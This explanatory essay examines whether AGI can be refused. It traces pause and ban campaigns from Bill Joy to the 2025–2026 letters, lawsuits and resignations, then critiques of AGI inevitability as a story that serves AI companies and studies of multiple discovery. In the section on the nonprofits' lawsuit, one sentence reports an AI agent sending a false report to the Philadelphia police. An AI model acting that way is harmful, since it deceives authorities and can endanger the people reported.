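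Some opponents of a pause now argue mainly that it could become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause today would probably mean never building superintelligence. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate existential risk. This mechanism is less convincing than Bostrom's, because investors have lost interest in AI before and come back, whereas an international ban could outlast their enthusiasm. But anyone who opposes a pause for either reason has accepted that people might be able to prevent superintelligence, and so can't treat its arrival as certain when comparing restraint with safety research.

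## The view that AGI can be refused, and how it spread in AI safety

For about two decades, researchers who feared AGI mostly assumed that nobody could stop it, so they worked on making it safe. Since 2022, a growing number have argued that people could refuse to build it. Some people fear that a ban on superintelligence might never end, though most AI safety researchers used to think such a ban impossible.

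### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000, Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. A conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed him. Joy expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he feared that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines would copy themselves out of control. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the research that led to them. Governments would verify that people had given them up, much as they verify arms treaties, and scientists would adopt an oath similar to the Hippocratic oath for doctors.

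Joy thought these technologies were worse than nuclear weapons partly because a small group could build them from knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. This also gave his critics their best argument, because it would make the technologies extremely hard to police. Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would take a totalitarian state to enforce and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. But he accepted narrower bans, for instance on machines that could replicate in the wild.

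In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential. He thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult, at least where the technology needed no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Companies now pursue AGI in a way that needs huge data centres full of chips that very few factories can make. The answer to Joy is therefore weaker against a ban on AGI than against a ban on molecular machines, although nobody in 2002 could be sure that AI would develop this way.

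### Why researchers left slowing AI aside

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote that people in AI safety would happily spend 15 years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people.

Their reasons were serious. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that a campaign by the AI safety community would mostly slow the most careful American companies, so someone more reckless might reach AGI first. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thought regulation would fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that the attempt would make AI researchers see safety researchers as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if the leading developers all held back, others would soon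 be able to destroy the world instead, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

Some motives were less high-minded. Grace mentions friendships with people at AI companies, fascination with the work, and the hope of living long enough to enjoy what AGI might bring. *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky each founded an organisation with high hopes for advanced technology, and that the people who joined tended to share those hopes. This may explain why so few of them questioned the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption was wrong. For most of that period nobody knew which line of research would lead to AGI, so a campaign to slow AGI would have had no obvious target.

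### Grace's answer to the arms race

Grace thought that her colleagues had accepted the idea of an arms race without checking whether AI fitted it. She compared three simple games between two rivals. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the second game, any building destroys everything, which costs each side ten units. In the third, there is a 50 per cent chance of that. One side's expected gains and losses are:

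| What the two sides do | No danger | Certain doom | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only its rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

If building AGI carries no danger, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, which is the usual idea of an arms race. If doom is certain, neither should build. If the chance of doom is 50 per cent, each side should copy the other. When the rival holds back, a side loses one unit by building and nothing by holding back. When the rival builds, it loses six units by building too and ten by holding back. Both sides could then hold back indefinitely without being forced to, provided each trusted the other to do the same.

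On these numbers, holding back together is stable only if the chance of doom is above 45 per cent, and few people who build AI think it is that high. But Grace says she made the numbers up, and she set extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, which is below the figure that Anthropic's head of alignment science gives for the next decade. Disagreement is the harder problem, because a developer who puts the risk at 1 per cent will still want to build, and everyone else then has a reason to join in.

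Grace also disputed the fear of alienating AI researchers, because they presumably don't want to destroy the world either. She didn't think ignorant regulators were a serious obstacle, since slowing an industry takes much less understanding than helping it. She also noticed a tendency to dismiss any temporary delay as worthless. Even a year would give safety researchers more time, and politics can change a lot in a year.

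She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI companies of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted to having little evidence. Events since then have counted against that guess. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the race continued. Her own game explains this, because a developer that believes in the danger may still build if it expects its rivals to.

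### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company, but none of the leading companies paused training.

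Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he didn't sign it. A week later, in TIME magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, which would be lowered as algorithms improved, and he wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was now demanding something close to the worldwide halt that, less than a year earlier, he had mentioned only as an exception to his argument that holding back was futile.

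Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023, and its supporters held their first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. MIRI, which had spent most of its existence on technical research, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first. Its leaders had said in 2020 that their main research programme had largely failed, and they now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They wanted governments to stop frontier AI development worldwide.

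In October 2024, Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, which described what such a policy might involve. It proposed that countries prevent superintelligence for 20 years, partly by banning AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their confinement. Governments would use the time to build international institutions, and only then try to develop very powerful AI under human control.

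In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a cosmologist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, argues that people can get what they want from AI without AGI. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He says governments could cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. Companies could still sell what he calls Tool AI, and humanity could decide to go further later. In the closing chapter, *The choice before us*, he calls the supposed inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate".

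This makes refusal much easier to accept, but the boundary is hard to maintain. Companies want autonomy because an assistant that needs constant supervision saves less labour. Many customers would therefore prefer the combination Aguirre wants to forbid. By 2026 developers were selling general-purpose systems that worked on their own for long periods.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, was shorter and stricter than its 2023 letter. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 800 people had signed by the time of its release, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The number soon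 passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right among the signatories.

### The shared argument and three different demands

These campaigners disagree about how dangerous AGI is and what to do about it, but they share an argument about whether people can refuse it:

1. Only a few companies and countries can build AGI.
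2. Each of them builds it by choice.
3. Laws and agreements can bind those choices.
4. So people can refuse AGI, for as long as those restrictions hold.

Hardly anyone denies that companies build AGI by choice. In an essay for the Guardian, Garrison Lovely accepts that powerful forces motivate the people who build technology, but argues that other people can shape those forces. The Mechanize founders would agree that the forces are powerful but doubt that others can shape them. Aguirre argues that few can build AGI because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. If AGI becomes cheap enough, many more people might be able to build it, and a ban would have to cover them too. Most of the dispute is about whether governments would agree to bind themselves and could check that others had complied.

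Even if all the premises are true, they show only that people *can* refuse AGI. Whether they should refuse it depends on how dangerous it is and what they would give up.

A ban, such as the one the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for, forbids a kind of AI until the ban is lifted. A conditional pause starts only if a specified event occurs. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops the relevant work and the others stop similar work until they have adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, in which 93 per cent agreed that AGI companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Pacing slows the whole field without stopping it.

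The conditional pause is probably the easiest of the three to support in advance, because it requires nothing until the condition is met. It is also easy to abandon. The law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revised its safety policy by February and would no longer commit to delaying potentially dangerous work on its own if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

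Someone can support pacing and still think AGI is inevitable, as Amodei seems to. A permanent ban, by contrast, makes sense only to someone who thinks people could do without AGI forever. Much of the movement's growth in 2026 came from people who asked for pacing, so it would be a mistake to assume they all think AGI can be refused.

### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that Amodei and Pachocki signed in July 2026, came from employees of the AI companies. It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*,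 counted 1,224 signatures a day after its release. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

An early tally in Mowshowitz's post put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. These shares are small, but the signatories included many of the most senior people. They wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague who posts online as viemccoy opposed stopping. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

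Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge was merely dangerous or almost certain to collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz largely shares Soares's fears but thinks fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. Mowshowitz is probably right, since the letter's influence comes from who signed it.

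Jacob Coxon went further when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had moved there from OpenAI partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. In his resignation post, quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he called entering the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

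Coxon didn't think the race was inevitable. He wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more viable, but that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He asked other researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave much the same explanation for why companies carry on, citing commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

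### Politicians and courts

The idea of slowing AI was also spreading among politicians. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent the companies' rush from causing a catastrophe. Later that month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

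On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. It begins with the Hugging Face attack and then describes other incidents, including one in which an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs consider developing AGI unlawful in itself.

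The comparison with other industries is only partly right. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but the law lets it develop the medicine first. The plaintiffs want to stop development as well, arguing that AI models have caused harm while their developers were still testing them. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. An order against the five companies would not bind their Chinese competitors.

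Some state governments have asked for less. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. This shows that a leading company can stop for a while, though OpenAI didn't say for how long.

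### Objections from within AI safety

Many people who take the danger seriously still oppose slowing AI, some because of the harm a delay could do. If AGI would cure ageing, people alive today could die while waiting for it. It might also protect humanity against other disasters, as the researcher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015. Grace replied that more limited AI could produce much of the medical progress, which is plausible but uncertain. The objection is strongest against a long ban and much weaker against a delay of a year or two, unless the delay proves hard to end.

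Others think campaigners will waste political capital. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post recommended "baby steps", such as research into how AI models work, because they cost little and provoke less backlash. The commenter also expected the public to resist a slowdown, arguing that most people are selfish and that even a small chance of enormous benefits would outweigh their fear of AI. Byrnes also worried about backlash, but the employees' letter is good evidence that talk of slowing down did not turn AI researchers as a whole against the safety community. His prediction that regulation would fail has held up better. By November 2026 Congress had still not regulated frontier AI, though Democrats who wanted to regulate it had just won control of Congress.

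Grace also left open the question of when to delay. Developers who can delay only for a limited time may do best to save the delay until they have advanced models to study. Amodei's case against a pause in 2023 was much the same. Anyone who relied on that argument needs to say when it would be late enough to pause.

### What caused the turn, and how far it went

The change of mind must have begun before ChatGPT came out, because Grace had been arguing about the subject for months by the time she published her essay three weeks later. Pessimism about alignment research also predated ChatGPT and clearly mattered at MIRI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then made AGI seem much closer and made the public more willing to listen to campaigners. The growing cost of training also helped the campaigners' case, because it left fewer companies for a government to control. For employees of those companies, the events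 of 2026 probably mattered most. The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, although worry about automated research was already growing.

The change is far from complete. *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable* began as a reply to a friend in technical AI safety, whose career plans rested on the belief that AI progress would not stop. Many researchers still plan this way, even if they don't think AGI is inevitable. One person can do very little to bring about an international ban, but may be able to make an AI system somewhat safer in case the ban never comes. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that nobody should work on a ban.

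## The view that inevitability is a story that serves AI companies

Some critics, many of them scholars of technology or the media, ask why so many people assume that a ban on AGI couldn't work. They think AI companies promote the belief that AGI is coming because that belief attracts investors and discourages governments from interfering.

### The sociotechnical imaginary

These critics often call the AGI future a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Their original definition was about nations, and Jasanoff redefined the term in 2015, as Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne recount in *Shaping the future*. She defined an imaginary as a collectively held vision of a desirable future, reached through science and technology, that is supported by institutions and performed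 in public.

At a news conference in Washington on 21 January 2025, President Trump announced an investment in AI data centres alongside Altman and the leaders of Oracle and SoftBank. "AGI is coming very, very soon," said SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, who expected superintelligence to follow and solve problems that nobody had thought people could solve. Son wanted the future he was describing, and he had the support of a president and some very rich companies. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes his remark at the start.

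One event can't show that people hold a vision collectively. According to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, a guide from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, one person's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. The vision of AGI easily meets both conditions among engineers and investors, though the wider public may not share it.

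A forecast covers only what will happen, while an imaginary also includes a view of how people ought to live. Hype exaggerates and usually fades, but an imaginary need not exaggerate, and Jasanoff calls it durable, unlike "mere ideas and fashions" (quoted in Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*). Imaginaries are harder to distinguish from ideologies, but people with opposed ideologies can share an imaginary. For example, Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

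*The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, another page from the Harvard programme, notes that imagined futures also help governments justify new spending on science and technology. Calling AGI an imaginary doesn't show that it won't arrive, because some imagined futures are realised. South Korea, for example, did build a large nuclear industry.

### Barkett's reading of Altman and Amodei

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026), a researcher at Columbia University, applied the concept to two essays that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published within weeks of each other in 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about 10,000. Barkett read both closely, looking at what the writers include, what they leave out and how their choice of words supports their authority. The study finds four moves in both essays:

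1. **Self-exemption.** The writer disowns the role of prophet and then plays it. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan and prevent most cancer.
2. **Teleological naturalisation.** The writer presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman proceeds from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked".
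3. **Qualified acknowledgement.** The writer admits a problem and immediately explains why it will turn out well. Altman raises the loss of jobs, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
4. **Implicit indispensability.** The writer describes a future that depends on AI companies without presenting them as businesses. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" can mean either humanity or the company.

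Barkett argues that two competitors with different attitudes to risk had good reason to sound different, so the similarity in how their essays work probably comes partly from the position they share. A simpler explanation is that both men wanted to reassure investors and regulators. Barkett accepts that this is partly right, but thinks such essays also help create the role of steward of humanity's future, which their writers then seem qualified to fill.

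The lamplighter example fits well, but Barkett's evidence for Amodei's belief in inevitability is a passage about democracy. In it, Amodei writes that basic moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could speed this up. He doesn't say there that AGI must come. A different essay, from 2026, would have been much better evidence, because Amodei says in it that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor.

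The fourth move is almost impossible to disprove. If Amodei had praised Anthropic at length, a critic would have called it self-promotion, and Barkett treats Amodei's near-silence about the company as a subtler way of promoting it.

Two essays are also a very small sample. Barkett acknowledges having no evidence about how readers responded, and no comparable company whose head wrote differently. It would help to compare the two essays with an equally hopeful one by a scientist who had nothing to sell. If that essay used the same rhetorical techniques, they would be more characteristic of optimistic essays than of AI companies.

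### How the belief lasts and what it justifies

Other critics focus more on money. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) asks why enthusiasm for AGI hasn't collapsed as enthusiasm for other technologies has. Ordinary hype makes an opportunity seem about to close, and disappointment often follows. A company that promises a new kind of insulin, for example, can visibly fail. "Deep hype" relies on a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise now and investors can go on believing it. This suits venture capitalists, who fund companies for years before the companies make a profit.

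AGI has been a vague target. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined it as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits, which is very different from matching human abilities. But when OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, critics could test the claim by trying the system and argue about what it lacked.

AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, is more concerned with what people use AGI to justify. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal that large takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate. He said people weren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so the best hope was to build the data centres and let AI solve the problem. AI Now objects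 that he doesn't explain how AI would solve it, and that much of the problem is political. This is a good objection, because even a brilliant design for a power grid needs governments to pay for it and local people to accept the pylons.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the spread of the belief that AGI is inevitable "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). In his account, executives repeat that AGI is 5 to 20 years away, which is soon enough to justify huge investments but far enough away to postpone accountability. Investors then provide money, researchers go where the funding is, and governments hesitate to regulate companies they regard as national champions.

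O'Sullivan also thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is timed by an algorithm. He concedes that American and European rules have addressed some existing harms, but says the political energy behind them has gone into hypothetical future systems. His claim that the word "alignment" assumes that superhuman AI will exist is less convincing. Researchers can study how to align such a system without assuming that it will be built, just as engineers can study how to contain a leak from a type of reactor that nobody has decided to build.

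In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the goal of building AGI to a group of overlapping movements. They call the group TESCREAL, an acronym that runs from transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They argue that these movements inherited the ambition to create superior beings from 20th-century eugenics. Even if that history is right, it can't settle whether AGI will arrive, and many people who work on AI have no interest in any of these movements. Gebru and Torres also object, independently of the history, that engineers test a product against its intended uses, so nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

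### Doom and abundance as one story

AI Now extends the criticism to people who fear AGI. It describes the promises of abundance and the warnings of extinction as "twin myths" that both make AI look supremely powerful. With O'Sullivan's point about who gains authority from them, the shared story goes like this:

1. AGI is coming.
2. It will transform the world, for better or worse.
3. Only the people building it understand it well enough to manage it.
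4. So everyone else should fund them and leave the decisions to them.

OpenAI's founders wrote in their 2015 founding announcement that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. O'Sullivan thinks such warnings turn executives into "reluctant guardians" who need a great deal of capital and very little regulation to carry that burden.

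In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that utopian and dystopian accounts both treat AI as something like a separate species. They regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, as they have with electricity.

People on both the left and the right are suspicious of the warnings. In June 2026 The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, mocked Amodei for offering a plan to stop "the products that are making him rich from wiping everyone out". An opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, *The real AI doomsday scenario?*, attacked his warnings about open-source models as "doom trolling" and argued that the government should leave those models alone. O'Sullivan fears that the warnings will lead to too little regulation, while the concern in the Examiner is that they will lead to too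 much. They could both be right if a company wanted light rules for itself and heavy ones for its rivals, but showing that a company wants this would require examining the rules it asks for.

The shared story describes Altman and Amodei much better than it describes everyone who talks about AI risk. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three imaginaries, using one text for each: MIRI's *The Problem* for existential risk, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for accelerationism, and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, for critical scholarship. Andreessen treats regulation and stagnation as the enemy. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when companies can build them.

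Their conclusion that all three camps present AI's course as predetermined fits DAIR no better than MIRI, since they say DAIR doesn't regard AI as inevitable. MIRI's prediction of extinction is also an odd example of an imaginary in Jasanoff's sense, because she thinks imaginaries begin with the hope of a better future, though she allows for fears too.

### Karpf on who should set the pace

Karpf's September 2026 reply to Amodei is more practical. Karpf agrees that AI companies should slow down and believes Amodei is sincere, but he objects to letting the companies decide how. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

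Karpf concentrates on Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence only because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. He thinks evaluators at Anthropic would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company's fraud came to light. He argues that if the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the company's investors will probably be funding them, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

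He proposes legal liability instead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter summarising his reply, he writes that if companies had to pay whenever their products hacked a website, they would slow down on their own to avoid being "fined out of existence".

Karpf is right about the evaluators, but he overstates his case in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had called on governments to require other leading companies to accept evaluators too. In his November essay, he went further and asked for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Karpf's other complaint, that Amodei only proposes rules that favour Anthropic, is harder to dismiss. According to Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter AI: Reset to Zero, Anthropic was already applying a version of the speed limit to itself, so its rivals would have to change more under the law. But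 a company that sincerely believed in a precaution would also adopt it first and then ask for a law. A proposal that disadvantaged Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

Other critics distrust the plan for companies to agree on limits among themselves. Such an agreement might break competition law, and in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They also suggest how to structure safety talks until Congress acts. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues in a Brookings article that AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation.

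### Whether it matters who benefits

A belief can be true even if someone profits from it. Smoke alarm makers benefit when people believe that house fires kill, which is true. In the newsletter about his reply, Karpf asked readers to order his forthcoming book, but that doesn't make him wrong either. An article in Lawfare sensibly concludes that policymakers should treat Amodei's views with healthy scepticism because he has so much money at stake.

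He deserves more scepticism when outsiders can't check what he says. Mathematicians can examine a proof that an AI produced, whoever owns the AI. It is much harder to verify an executive's judgement that the world is safer with his company in the race, or that nobody could enforce a pause. His company also gains most from those judgements, so nobody should accept them on his word.

A second reply is that many people who warn of doom don't believe that AGI's builders can manage it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can manage AGI with current methods, and they want a ban. Mowshowitz shares their fears, and his *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticises Amodei for committing to the race and saying that others would go ahead regardless. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic when he resigned.

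AI Now answers that warnings help the industry regardless of intent, because they advertise AI as all-powerful and encourage a race with China. This argument has some force, since fear of what Google might do with AGI helped persuade Altman to start OpenAI. But AI Now offers little evidence that the warnings have helped the industry on balance. By 2026 they had also led to a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, which is against the interests of companies trying to build it.

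The third reply is that AI has become far more capable since much of this criticism appeared. AI Now cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who held that large models can only remix what people have already made. Their claim is very hard to reconcile with an AI solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as a technology that did not yet exist and might not be feasible, and O'Sullivan complained that researchers had been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century. The surveyed researchers may still be right that scale alone was not enough, but critics can no longer treat AGI as a fantasy invented for investors.

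The rest of the criticism doesn't depend on AI being weak. Even if AGI is certain to arrive, it doesn't follow that the companies building it should decide how fast to go or who benefits. If anything, rising capabilities strengthen Karpf's case, because the more powerful a technology is, the more reason there is for someone outside the company to control it. Barkett proposes public forums where AI companies would have to argue openly as businesses with their own interests, and where participants would identify which decisions are still open. Barkett admits that such forums would be hard to design, because even the developers don't know exactly what their systems will be able to do.

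## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

Part of the argument that AGI is inevitable is much older than the AI companies that may benefit from it. People often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. Heilbroner and the Mechanize founders both took this as a sign that technologies come in a fixed order, whoever invents them.

### Ogburn, Thomas and Merton

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, natural selection, the sewing machine and the discovery of Neptune. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know it in advance.

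Ogburn's explanation was that inventions are made mostly from things that already exist. The telegraph combined a code with batteries, coils and circuits that people already had, and anyone who knew of both boats and steam engines would probably think of putting an engine in a boat. People can't make an invention before its parts exist, however much they need it. Once the parts exist, many people have them, and several may see how they fit together.

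Barnett and colleagues give examples of people in different countries making the same invention at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain apparently first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

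Robert Merton, the sociologist who called such cases "multiples", went further than Ogburn. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that multiples suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Two years earlier, he had argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his examples, mentioned in the University of Turku blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is the 18th-century scientist Henry Cavendish. He left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people who could not have copied them later made them again.

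### How common multiples are

Merton's claim is hard to disprove. A discovery made by two people counts as a multiple, and when only one person makes it, Merton can say that the winner got there before the others had finished. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton supported this by pointing to how much scientists worry about priority. That worry shows that scientists expect rivals, but not that the rivals would have succeeded. Lists of multiples also include only things that somebody did invent, so they leave out any device that was possible in 1700 but that nobody has thought of yet.

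Clancy's research review *How common is independent discovery?* points out that lists of examples show only that independent discovery happens, not how often. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that someone else published first in about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database, separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in about 2.9 per cent of cases. At most about 0.02 per cent of American patent applications led to a dispute between people who had invented the same thing.

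Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 3 per cent chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent. The average discovery is therefore far from inevitable within a generation.

But the average discovery isn't very important, and many researchers pursue the ones they can see will matter. If a discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being made each year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years falls to about 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main advances in knowledge are robust, while the smaller ones that branch off them are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

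AGI doesn't depend on any one inventor, since several very rich companies are trying to build it. Some of the ideas that led towards it may have depended on a particular group. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, focused mainly on improving machine translation, and it isn't obvious how long anyone else would have taken to find the same design.

### What counts as the same invention

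The number of multiples also depends on how loosely one describes an invention. Ogburn and Thomas credited the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years apart. They credited Kant and Laplace with the same theory of how the solar system formed, though Ogburn acknowledged that Laplace's was more scientifically detailed.

Newer methods haven't solved this problem. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had replaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new work but not the old. They treat such papers as multiples and conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. In one of their examples, the 1953 papers on DNA's double helix by Watson and Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling both replaced Linus Pauling's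 mistaken triple helix. But papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and the two DNA papers weren't independent, because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

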